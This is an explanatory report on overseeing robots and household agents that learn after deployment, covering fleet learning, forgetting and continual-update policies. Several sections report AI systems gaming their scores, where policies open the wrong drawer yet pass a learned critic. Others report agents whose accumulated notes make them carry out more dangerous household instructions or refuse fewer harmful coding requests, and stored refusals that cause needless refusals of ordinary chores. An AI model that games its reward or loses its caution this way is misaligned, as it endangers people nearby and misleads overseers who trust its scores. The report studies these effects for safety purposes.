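# Oversight of robots that learn on their own in homes, traffic and earthquake monitoring

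## What it means for a robot to learn on its own

A robot learns on its own when data from its daily use change its behaviour in a lasting way and no person labels, corrects or approves the individual examples. This is still uncommon. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after installation, describes how laboratories and manufacturers usually train a robot in simulation or from human demonstrations and then leave its software unchanged. Engineers have a reason to let robots keep learning, because homes, habits and the robot's own parts change over time. But a robot that was safe when it arrived may behave differently six months later, so the people around it have reason to ask who is monitoring it.

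### Which machines count

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or other powered parts. "Autonomy" here means only that the machine can do its intended task from what it senses, without a person stepping in. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars both fit the definition.

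"Autonomous" has a much stronger meaning in the artificial intelligence vocabulary of ISO/IEC (2022), where it describes a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. Hardly any household machine would meet that definition, so a buyer who sees a robot described as "autonomous" can infer little about whether it learns.

Most traffic and earthquake systems are not robots under the ISO definition, because they are fixed networks of sensors, software and signs or alerts that don't move around or handle objects. For example, roadside detectors feed a program that sets the speed on an overhead sign, and seismic sensors feed a program that sends warnings to phones. The closer term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is an "internet of things" system, which can include sensors, actuators and the gateways that connect them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026),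 in *Safety in Embodied AI*, use a broader category that ranges from simple sensor-only devices, such as door locks that recognise faces, through cars and humanoids to robots with lasting memories. Fixed networks belong in the discussion because they sense, decide and act on the public without a person approving each action.

### Policies, weights and kinds of training

A policy is the learned rule that determines what a machine does in response to what it senses. In many current robots, the policy is a neural network, which stores what it has learned in a long list of numbers called weights. The network takes in camera images and joint positions as numbers, combines them using the weights, and outputs motor commands. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the commands closer to what the trainer wants. A vision-language-action model is a policy of this kind that takes in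 camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements.

Reacting is different from learning. Nguyen and colleagues separate a fast loop from a slow one. In the fast loop, which lasts milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and moves while its policy stays the same. In the slow loop, which lasts hours to months, experience changes the policy. A vacuum cleaner that turns away from a chair leg is running the fast loop. If a month of collisions leads it to keep farther from every chair, the slow loop has changed its policy.

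In supervised learning, a person supplies the right answer for each example. Someone might label thousands of floor photographs "cable", "sock" or "pet bowl", and the network trains until it gives the same labels. Copying a demonstration works the same way. A person controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation) to load a dishwasher, and the recorded movements serve as the answers.

Unsupervised learning, in the narrow technical sense, means that an algorithm looks for structure in data that nobody has labelled with correct answers. For example, a vacuum cleaner's records of wheel resistance might fall into a few groups that happen to match carpet, tile and wood, although nobody labelled the records by floor type.

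In self-supervised learning, a network learns from correct answers taken from the data itself. For example, software can hide part of a kitchen photograph and train the network to fill in the gap, using the hidden part as the correct answer. A robot's cameras and joint sensors produce data for this kind of training all day.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score that measures how well an attempt went. The lecture slides of Stanford's *RL for Robots* describe it as a loop in which the robot carries out actions from its policy, observes what happens, updates the policy and repeats. A robot that practises opening a drawer might get one point when the drawer opens and none otherwise. In a real kitchen, somebody has to close the drawer after each success, perhaps thousands of times. One remedy in the slides is to train a second policy that undoes the work of the first.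 Another is a cycle of chores, each of which leaves the room ready for the next: putting the cup in the coffee machine, picking it up, putting it back and wiping up any spill. Either method lets the person leave the room, which is convenient but means that nobody there is watching the robot.

These technical labels do not specify how closely people are involved. Reinforcement learning can run with an operator standing by, and it may work better that way. In HIL-SERL, a system Nguyen and colleagues describe, a person corrected robot arms while they practised. The arms reached 100% success within one to two and a half hours, and by the end the person no longer needed to intervene. Without the corrections, success fell to 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. The relevant distinction for oversight is whether a person labels, corrects or approves the individual examples. From here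 on, "unsupervised learning" means any learning in which nobody does so, including reinforcement learning with an automatic score and self-supervised training on whatever the cameras recorded.

### Where a person can still stop a bad change

Four arrangements are possible for a machine already in use. They run here from the most human checking to the least.

**A frozen policy** does not change between approved releases. Standards writers still treat a similar arrangement as normal. In its draft revision of the robotics vocabulary, ISO (2025) notes that a robot's control program is usually created before installation and that only the manufacturer can modify it afterwards. A person can stop a bad change by refusing to release it, and no learned change can arise in the home without that person's approval. The drawback is that the policy cannot adapt when the home changes.

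**Periodic retraining with a reviewed release** lets machines in use supply data while people control the result. Robots send recordings to the company, engineers retrain a copy of the policy, and someone tests the candidate before approving it. Staff may never look at most of the recordings, so the learning can be unsupervised even though people review the release. A person can intervene when choosing the data, reading the test results or approving the release. The company can also send the new version to a few machines first, and it can order a rollback, which returns machines to an earlier, known version.

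Fleet learning pools the experience of many robots to update one policy that they all run. In **continual fleet learning**, these updates continue without a person approving each version. People do most of their work in advance by choosing the score, deciding which data to exclude and designing an automatic update check that a learned change must pass before machines in use receive it. Afterwards they can pause the updates or roll them back. A mistake that gets through the check reaches every machine, but pooled records can also reveal a pattern that a single household would put down to bad luck.

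**Learning on the single machine** changes the policy inside one home, and the manufacturer may not know that anything changed. It can be very quick. Nguyen and colleagues describe DayDreamer, an experiment in which a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, without anyone returning it to its starting position. It then took ten minutes to learn to withstand light pushes and to get back on its feet after hard ones. In another system, TTT-Parkour, a humanoid scans unfamiliar ground, rebuilds it in simulation and retrains there, all in under ten minutes. No review board works that fast, so oversight is mostly set up beforehand. Engineers can freeze the main policy and let the robot learn only a small correction on top of it, as a system named ResFiT does. They can also add a safety guard, a fixed rule outside the learned policy that blocks or replaces a forbidden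 action. Afterward, the person in the room can press stop, and the owner can restore the factory version if the machine still holds a copy.

Continual fleet learning and learning on a single machine both fit what ISO/IEC calls continuous learning, which it defines as ongoing training during the operation phase of a system's life. Products can mix arrangements. For example, a robot might control its arms with a frozen policy and still learn the map of a flat on its own.

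A robot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot's state as a policy plus four other parts. One of these is memory, which holds stored experience, a library of skills and sometimes a learned model for predicting what happens next. Suppose a household robot keeps written notes on what worked and consults them before each chore. After one hurried evening, it notes that its owner accepts pans left on the hob. It now leaves them there, although its policy is identical to the one the manufacturer tested. Li and colleagues, who write mainly about deliberate attacks, list repeated unsafe behaviour among the results of a corrupted memory. An innocent mistake could persist in the same way, and an inspector who compared only the weights would not find it. Learning after deployment therefore has to include any lasting change in behaviour that comes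 from data gathered in use, wherever the robot stores it.

### Distribution shift, forgetting and reward hacking

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it now runs in. A robot that practised with ceramic mugs may crush a paper cup. Nguyen and colleagues trace such shifts to changes in the surroundings, in the robot's own hardware, in the knowledge it needs and in what people expect of it. These changes are seldom obvious, since a worn motor or a drifting sensor may at first make the robot's work only slightly worse. Freezing a policy gives no protection against distribution shift, which is the best argument for letting robots learn. But a policy that adapts to a house full of holiday guests may then work less well in an ordinary week.

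Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill or safe habit through later training. It happens because old and new tasks share the same weights. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm five tasks in a row: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. They scored each task out of 100, with partial credit. A model trained only to stack bowls scored 100, and one trained only to hang the cup scored 97.5. The model trained on all five tasks in a row ended with scores of 20 and 0 on those two tasks. When the researchers kept a small store of old demonstrations and used it for about a fifth of the later training steps, the average score over the five tasks rose from 31.4 to 97.2.

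*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic finding. In simulation, large models already trained on broad data often kept their old skills when engineers replayed as little as 2% of the earlier examples. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because when Liu and colleagues replayed nothing, success on earlier tasks in one set of tests fell by about 70 to 75 percentage points. They also found that a few steps of retraining quickly restored lost skills, but this helps only if someone has noticed the loss. Neither experiment measured safe habits. A habit such as slowing down near a crawling child might go unused for months, and replay protects it only if the stored examples include it. Some forgetting is useful, however. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot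 with a new part should discard the old part's calibration.

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what people wanted. It can happen because the score is only a stand-in for the task, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only the scores of a vision-language model, a network that checks images against a written description. The model often indicated success too early. Its scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, as anyone looking at the nut would have seen.

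*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is harder to catch. The researchers trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a network that estimates from eight video frames whether an attempt succeeded. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm opened a different drawer instead of the middle one also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of the middle drawer raised success and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. When the researchers moved the policies to a real arm, success was 17.5% after the Robometer training, up from 10.8%, and wrong-drawer failures were 24.2%, up from 8.3%.

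The reason is arithmetic. In an idealised form of this training, each outcome ends up with a new frequency proportional to

old frequency × e^(score/β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the new policy to the old one. At the start most failed attempts barely moved any drawer, and they scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored far higher, so it displaced those feeble attempts just as true successes did. A standard accuracy check missed the problem. Given one success and one failure picked at random, Robometer ranked the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, little better than a coin toss, but such failures made up only about a sixth of the total and the average hid them. A supervisor who watched the success rate would have approved this update. Luo and colleagues largely removed the effect by scoring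 each attempt again on images in which software had put the other drawers back in place, a repair that depended on knowing what to look for.

### Three questions for any learning machine

A description of a robot that learns on its own should specify what may change, which might be a map, a store of notes, a small correction to a frozen policy or every weight in the network. It should also specify what must stay fixed, such as a safety guard.

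Who checks a change, and when, can vary. The manufacturer's staff might read test results before a release, an automatic update check might replace them, or the only check might be an owner who happens to be in the kitchen. Whoever or whatever does the checking also needs evidence that can reveal the fault, and the drawer experiment shows the risk of relying on a single rising number.

How quickly someone notices harm depends on who receives reports and whether anyone compares them across machines. Undoing a learned change requires a saved earlier version, which for a robot with memories must include its notes as well as its weights. Even if a company can restore last month's policy in an hour, some effects can't be reversed, such as an earthquake alert that has already sent people running for the stairs.

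## Robot fleets that train on their own work

In two experiments from 2026, fleets of robots raised their success rates within hours by training on their own attempts. The robots, made by the Chinese company AGIBOT, practised jobs such as making tea and packing phones while a central computer kept sending them updated policies. Neither research team reported how often the robots hurt someone or broke something, and both teams relied on people more than the phrase "learning from experience" suggests.

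### One policy for sixteen robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single vision-language-action model to do eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks were grocery work: restocking a shelf, correcting misplaced items, loading a freezer and loading an open cooler. The other four were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each.

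Before the fleet started, the policy trained on 652.5 hours of stored data. About half were successful demonstrations by people, and another 128 hours came from attempts by older policies, including failed ones. In the remaining 188 hours, a person deliberately steered robots through typical failures.

The fleet then ran a loop for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new data:

1. Each robot attempts its task with the current policy and uploads the complete attempt to a shared store.
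2. A central computer trains the policy on roughly equal amounts of new and older data.
3. After every 50 training steps, the computer sends the updated policy to all the robots.
4. Each robot loads the update before its next attempt.

In a timed run, a finished attempt typically became available for training in 41 seconds, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. Because all 16 robots shared one policy, a failed attempt to make a cocktail could change the software used to restock the freezer. Wang and colleagues froze the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions, so only the part that produces movements kept learning.

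After four hours of fleet practice, the average score over the eight tasks reached 95%. A policy that only imitated the human demonstrations scored 76%. Reinforcement learning on the stored data raised this to 88% before the practice began, so practice accounted for 7 of the 19 points gained. It helped more on the long tasks, where it raised the average from 79% to 91%.

The 95% figure includes partial credit, so it is not strictly a success rate. Each attempt at a grocery task either succeeded or failed, but for the long tasks, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half marks for a small flaw or a single retry. An attempt to make tea that failed at one of eight steps would still score 87.5%, even if that failure meant no tea was made.

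### Crediting early actions for late results

During training, an attempt earned one point if it succeeded and none otherwise. A robot receives 30 movement commands a second, so a five-minute attempt contains 9,000 commands but produces only one score. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AGIBOT's own account of the experiment, notes that a failure late in tea-making may come from a poor grasp much earlier. The training method has to identify that grasp without anyone pointing it out.

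It does so by value learning. A second network estimates how much a situation is worth, given what the robot is about to do over the next second. Training pushes each estimate towards this target:

value now = score earned in this second + 0.997 × value one second later

At first, only the final second before a success has a clear value. Once the network has learned that value, it assigns most of it to the second before, and repeated training extends this process back to the first grasp. If a certain grip on the teapot usually leads to a spill, the value of that grip falls, even though nothing has gone wrong yet when the robot picks up the pot.

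The network predicts a range of values for the actions in the store. For the "value one second later", training uses a point in that range rather than the average, and picks a higher point when the prediction is more certain. An average could hide a rare way of pouring that works reliably. When Wang and colleagues replaced the range with a single number, the score on the long tasks fell from 91% to 78%.

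The policy then shifts towards high-value actions, using the same rule as in the wrong-drawer experiment but with these learned values instead of the score. The old frequencies in the rule come from a fixed policy that imitates the human demonstrations, which keeps the robots fairly close to what people showed them.

The factor of 0.997 also rewards speed. At the start of an attempt, a success three minutes away is worth 0.58 points, and one five minutes away is worth 0.41. The trained robots finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average than robots that only imitated demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fewer hesitations and retries. The score had no separate term for gripping force or distance from a bystander.

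The same calculation included human interventions. Operators could take control when they judged that an attempt needed correcting, and the system stored their movements alongside the robot's. Training credited both according to how the attempt ended, so it did not assume that the person was right. Corrections can show a robot how to get out of trouble it would not escape alone. A rival method that imitated corrections and successful attempts scored only 73% on the long tasks. But Wang and colleagues did not run their loop without interventions, so their results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

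### Using failures to choose which successes to copy

A person can watch and correct only a few robots at once, which limits the size of a fleet that needs corrections. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues tested Collective Experience Learning, a method that needs no new corrections once fleet training begins. They used up to 96 robots and trained a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks.

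People still taught the first version. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average, and a round of training with human takeovers raised this to 81.0%. After that, the operators stopped correcting the robots, and each fleet trained on its own attempts for about seven to eight hours. The method works as follows:

1. **Sort the attempts.** An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Successes go into a shared store as examples to copy. The policy never copies a failed attempt.
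2. **Describe each moment in numbers.** A frozen image network summarises what the cameras see, and the software adds the positions of the robot's joints. Two moments with similar numbers probably show the same stage of the task.
3. **Take a clip from the failure.** The software uses up to three seconds of the failed attempt, leaving out the last third of a second, when the task may already have gone wrong.
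4. **Search the successes.** It looks for the best-matching stretch in each stored success, allowing for differences in speed, and keeps the ten closest matches. It then adds a second before and after each match.
5. **Copy those stretches more often.** The policy trains on successful actions from the whole store, but it sees the matched stretches more frequently.

In one example, a robot failed to insert a second flower into a vase. The search found three clips in which robots succeeded, and the movements in those clips were then used more often in training.

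Each new example starts with a weight of 0.5. After each search, the software multiplies every weight by 0.88 and adds up to 1 for a match. A new example rises to 1.44 if it fully matches and falls to 0.44 if it doesn't match, so training draws the matched example more than three times as often. The matched example's weight then falls with later searches unless similar failures keep occurring.

The three-second clip works best when the cause of a failure comes shortly before the failure itself. If a robot gripped a charger badly two minutes before dropping it, the clip would show the drop but not the bad grip. Value learning can in principle trace the fault further back, but it requires training an extra network whose estimates may be wrong.

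### Better policies, but not from every fleet

Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials per task, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. The improvement carried over to these other machines of the same model, but the trials don't establish how well the policies would work on another model or in an unfamiliar home. The table gives success rates for the largest fleet tried on each task. The last column gives the results when six people teleoperated the robots.

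| Task | Robots in training | Before fleet training | After fleet training | People by teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The policies beat the human operators on every task, but the operators' results varied widely. In phone packing, one person succeeded in 5 of 20 trials and two others each succeeded in 19 of 20.

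Training sometimes made small fleets worse. Success at phone packing fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight, and success at phone charging fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two. Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the fleet's size, so smaller fleets had less data. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes may have been too few and too similar to cover the ways the robots failed.

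Even a fleet of 16 robots got worse when the researchers switched off the search and let the policy copy all successes equally. Its success rate at phone packing fell to 64.2%, compared with 86.7% with the search on. This was surprising because Yu and colleagues had proved that, under certain conditions, copying successes equally improves a policy and favouring the matched ones improves it more. In their simplified model, the benefit of copying a successful step grows with the square of how often robots fail at that step, so practice on a step that fails 40% of the time helps 16 times as much as practice on one that fails 10% of the time. But the proof covers only one very small update using successes from the current policy. It does not rule out a decline in the real fleet, which made thousands of updates and reused attempts from older versions.

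### What people still did

Neither experiment was unsupervised learning in the sense used here, because people corrected or labelled individual attempts in both.

| Job | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating the tasks | Before fleet training | Before fleet training |
| Steering robots through typical failures | Before fleet training | None reported |
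| Taking over from a robot in difficulty | During fleet training | Before fleet training only |
| Marking attempts as successes or failures | Training used these marks; the paper does not specify who made them | Operators marked every attempt |
| Resetting the scene | Not specified | Operators |
| Watching for danger | Not specified | Operators |
| Repairing robots | Not specified | Operators |
| Scoring the final tests | Trained evaluators | Written criteria; scorers not specified |

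The largest run in Collective Experience Learning lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 and produced 9,834 attempts. All 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. The rest of the time, the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, and a person had to judge the result of each one and reset the table.

Having people judge every practice attempt would be hard to sustain outside a test site. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AGIBOT expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. If 40,000 robots each made one attempt every four minutes, people would have to judge 10,000 attempts a minute. Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate the judging. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, a system in which software agents improve the policies of real robots, already uses automated resets and success checks. Automating the judging also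 removes the person who might notice a mistake, such as a robot opening the wrong drawer.

### Neither experiment measured harm

Wang and colleagues reported task scores and completion times, and listed the lack of an explicit model of safety as one of their method's limitations. Yu and colleagues reported success rates and equipment faults. Neither paper gives a count of injuries, near misses or broken objects. The missing counts are not evidence that harm occurred, but a success rate of 98% is not enough to show whether a robot is safe to have around.

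Some kinds of damage counted as task failures in Collective Experience Learning. A robot failed the flower task if it knocked over the vase or made no progress for more than eight seconds, and it failed the stool task if it poked the table. The published rates combine damage and stalling, although a householder would much rather have a robot that pauses than one that hits the furniture. If a robot squeezed a phone too hard but packed it correctly, the attempt could still count as a success and be stored as an example to copy.

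The final tests also cover only the finished policies. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, warns that a policy can be safe after training and still cause harm while gathering experience. In the 96-robot run, at least two robots failed most of their attempts. At a staffed site, such failures waste time and perhaps damage a few phones. In an occupied kitchen, the robots would be practicing around people who had not agreed to take part.

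Fleet learning also creates hazards outside the policy. In the 96-robot run, cloud servers calculated the robots' movements, and a fault interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. A command calculated before a crash could reach the robot after its restart, when its arms were in a different position, and cause the wrong movement without producing an error. To prevent this, the researchers' software attaches an identifier to every command and discards outdated ones.

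### The argument for never stopping

In a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems trained by reinforcement learning should never stop learning after release. They object to what they call "train-then-fix", in which engineers train a policy, freeze it and retrain it when it gets noticeably worse. They identify four sources of change that no finite period of training can fully anticipate:

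- **The system's own actions.** A ride-hailing program that sends a driver across town changes which drivers are available for the next passenger. A household robot that always puts cups on a low shelf may likewise change where people leave them.
- **Changes in the surroundings or the hardware.** Demand shifts with the seasons, and a robot's joints wear out.
- **Changing goals.** Owners, companies and lawmakers may want different behaviour next year.
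- **New situations.** The world is more varied than any policy can represent, so a system will eventually meet something its training did not cover, including rare disasters.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the best possible policy must be out of practical reach. A program that has solved draughts can stop learning, because further training can't improve its play. Second, the system must keep receiving a score that its designers can trust. Behdin and colleagues reason that if both conditions hold, any policy the system settles on will still have room for improvement in some situations, and the score provides a way to improve it.

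The main examples come from software. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, updates its code-suggestion model every one and a half to two hours. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a matching system that learned from live results brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

In tests of its earlier fleet-training system, SOP, AGIBOT found that robots succeeded less often and worked more slowly when moved to unfamiliar places, but recovered after a few hours of training there. In the company's tests, three hours of the robots' own practice improved performance by roughly 30%, while another 80 hours of expert data added only about 4%.

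### The case for freezing

The main reason to freeze a policy is that its test results then still apply to the policy in use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes this argument about an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests, then learns from its users for six months and drifts from the version evaluators tested. The same could happen to a robot, although its mistakes would be physical.

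Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are not a safe alternative, because they either get worse as the world changes or need people to intervene. They are right that a fixed policy is still exposed to distribution shift, but a robot that detects a worn gripper can stop and call for repair instead of experimenting with new grips.

Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual adaptation. Their disagreement is mainly about whether people or the learning system itself should decide when and how to update. The four sources of change are reasons to update a policy, but not reasons to send updates to robots without review. Collective Experience Learning fits a reviewed process quite well, since its fleets trained for less than a working day and the researchers then tested a fixed version. A manufacturer could do the same, then release the versions that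 improved and discard the ones that a small fleet had made worse. Review would delay updates somewhat, so a robot in a new shop might work badly for a few days longer.

Neither fleet experiment ran long enough to show what happens when learning never stops, and neither team tested whether safe habits survived the updates.

A trustworthy score is even harder to get in homes. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner gets only sporadic feedback there and that a failing sensor can corrupt what it learns. A robot might also have a reliable score for one task and none for another. It can often detect whether the dishwasher is full, but it may have no record of frightening a visitor. In that case the argument supports letting the robot learn to load dishes, but not letting the same training change how it moves around people.

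Mistakes in the software examples also do less harm. A bad code suggestion wastes a few seconds, and a poor match makes a passenger wait. Even so, Lyft alternated between the old and new systems in live service to check safety and performance before it released the new one worldwide. Behdin and colleagues recommend similar monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

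Methods intended for safe, continual learning still involve trade-offs. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared several of them on benchmark tasks. Those designed to limit safety violations had fewer violations but lost more of their earlier skills than those designed to prevent forgetting. One method that combined both aims had the fewest violations in a set of robot tasks, but it also earned less reward.

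*SafeAdapt* (2026) offers a compromise between freezing a policy and letting it change freely. Before further training, the method calculates a region of weights in which every policy satisfies a stated safety rule on the original task. Training can then change the weights only within that region. The method worked in simple simulated grids, where a program moves from square to square and must avoid hazards such as holes in the ice. A household robot has far more weights and far more ways to cause harm, and the guarantee would cover only the rules that someone had written down.

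## Household agents that became less safe by practising harmless chores

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether household agents keep their safe habits as they learn. They used a simulated home and agents built on seven language models. In each agent, a language model planned the task and other software carried out the steps. After practising only harmless chores, the agents carried out more of the researchers' dangerous instructions, whichever model they used. Practice gave the agents only a store of notes and did not change the models' weights.

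### How the agents learned from notes

The memory works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts a chore.
2. A language model condenses the attempt into short notes, such as a title and a sentence or two of advice.
3. When a new instruction arrives, the software picks the three most relevant notes.
4. It adds them to the prompt, the text that the language model reads before it plans.

In simplified form:

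plan = model(instruction + relevant notes)

Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. In Agent Workflow Memory, the software writes all the notes in advance and they then stay fixed, so a manufacturer could read them before release. In ReasoningBank, the agent judges its own attempt after every chore and adds new notes, including lessons from failures. The learning happens on the individual machine, and nobody has to read the notes it adds.

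### More dangerous instructions carried out

The chores and the dangerous instructions came from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a test with 750 tasks in a simulated home. Of these, 450 are hazardous, covering ten kinds of harm to people or property. Zhao and colleagues used 269 harmless tasks for practice and 269 hazardous ones for the safety test. The hazardous instructions included breaking a window and putting a lit candle in a cabinet.

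GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether each agent had complied. The paper calls the compliance rate an "attack success rate", although nobody was trying to trick the agents. A lower rate is safer, and an agent could lower it by refusing or by making a plan that didn't work.

The table shows the share of dangerous instructions that the agents carried out. Zhao and colleagues plotted the results with growing notes for all seven models but gave exact figures for only five.

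| Model | No notes | Fixed notes | Growing notes | Longer prompt, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 39.0% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 27.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4% | 29.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

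With fixed notes, GPT-4o carried out about 78 of the 269 dangerous instructions, up from 57, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 105, up from 81. Qwen3-235B's increase of only about nine instructions could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all seven models.

As the notes grew, the researchers repeated the safety test after every 20 chores. Compliance with unsafe requests rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 harmless web tasks, the compliance of an agent using Qwen3-32B rose slowly from about 52% to just over 55%.

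Notes also make the prompt longer, and a long prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and had GPT-4o pad the instructions with repetitive detail until the prompt was equally long. The results, shown in the last column of the table, stayed within 3.3 percentage points of those without notes. For most models, the content of the notes therefore mattered much more than their length. The evidence is again weak for Qwen3-235B, because padding shifted its result as much as the growing notes did, though in the opposite direction.

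The automated judge adds some uncertainty. When Yin and colleagues compared an earlier model, GPT-4, with human raters on the same benchmark, the two agreed about 90 to 92% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o's verdicts also correlated strongly with human ones. Errors that are equally common before and after practice would largely cancel out, but not if the notes made plans tidier and the judge was more likely to rate tidy plans as workable.

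### Why harmless notes had this effect

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to notes from completed chores, which cover how to act but rarely when to refrain. In the candle example, one of the three notes was to find and activate key components, such as lighting. This is good advice in a dark room, but the agent decided it was relevant because the candle had to be lit before going into the cabinet, and planned to light it and put it inside.

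Three annotators examined cases in which adding notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They chose one main cause for each. The household results varied by model:

- In 37 to 53% of cases, a note encouraged an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as switching something on.
- In 19 to 43%, it supplied a general routine, such as opening a container and putting something inside.
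- In 18 to 39%, the notes mainly helped the agent write its plan in a usable format.

In the household test with Qwen3-14B, agents also complied with dangerous instructions more often when they retrieved seven or nine notes of advice than when they retrieved one or three, although every note came from a harmless chore.

The formatting cases point to another explanation, which is that practice made the agents more competent. Yin and colleagues found that agents on their test usually avoided harm by planning badly. Of nine agent designs using GPT-4, the most cautious refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions. For instructions that an agent does not refuse outright, they model the result as

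share carried out = θ × (1 − α)

where θ is the chance that the agent succeeds at a comparable safe task, and α is the chance that it recognises the danger and deliberately fails. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its safe chores and deliberately avoids danger 40% of the time. It will carry out 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the dangerous instructions. If practice raises its success at chores to 65% and its caution stays the same, that share becomes 39%. These inputs are invented, but the rise matches the one measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any loss of caution.

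Zhao and colleagues did not separate skill from caution in this way. The cabinet catches fire in either case, but the remedy differs. If the notes have weakened an agent's caution, deleting them should help. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety test for agents with memory, supports this, as agents gave far fewer unsafe answers when the researchers removed the altered memory. If the agent was safe only because it was clumsy, a more capable version will need a safety guard from the start.

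Recognising a hazard may not be enough either. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a later household benchmark in which many agents perceived the danger but still made unsafe plans. The sample prompts in Zhao and colleagues' paper gave agents little reason to be cautious, as they never mention safety and tell the agent that if items are missing, "you can still give it a try".

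### Storing refusals as well

A robot in a real home would sometimes receive a dangerous instruction while still learning. Zhao and colleagues therefore mixed 50 hazardous tasks into the practice and varied which notes the agents kept from them. One group kept only notes from dangerous tasks it had carried out, another kept only notes from tasks it had refused, and a third kept both.

Storing successful dangerous actions made the agents progressively less safe. Storing refusals kept compliance low, and in the household test, agents that stored only refusals were the safest with every model tested. Agents that stored both were in between.

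But agents with stored refusals completed fewer harmless chores. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a rise in needless refusals, although the household charts show completed chores, not refusals. A robot that remembers refusing to light a candle in a cabinet might also refuse to light one on a birthday cake. An annoyed owner might then clear the memory or switch to a less cautious setting, and lose the protection.

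### Four routes to lost safety

An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found the same kind of decline in agents that work on computers. The study used "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's own learning leads to unintended harm, and tested four things that an agent might change about itself.

| What changed | How the agent changed it | What the researchers found |
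|---|---|---|
| Model weights | It trained on tasks or other data that it had generated | Safety scores fell for every model tested this way |
| Memory | It stored lessons from repairing software | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | It wrote small programs and reused them later | On average, 65.5% of later tasks ended unsafely |
| Workflow | It rearranged its own working steps to score better at coding | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

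The memory result is the closest to Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and it helps show whether the agent became more skilled or less cautious. Better planning cannot explain why an agent stops refusing, so at least some caution was lost. Harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, a smaller change than the fall in refusals, so many requests that the agent no longer refused still did not end in harm. The tool figure is harder to interpret because the 25 test cases were built around known security weaknesses.

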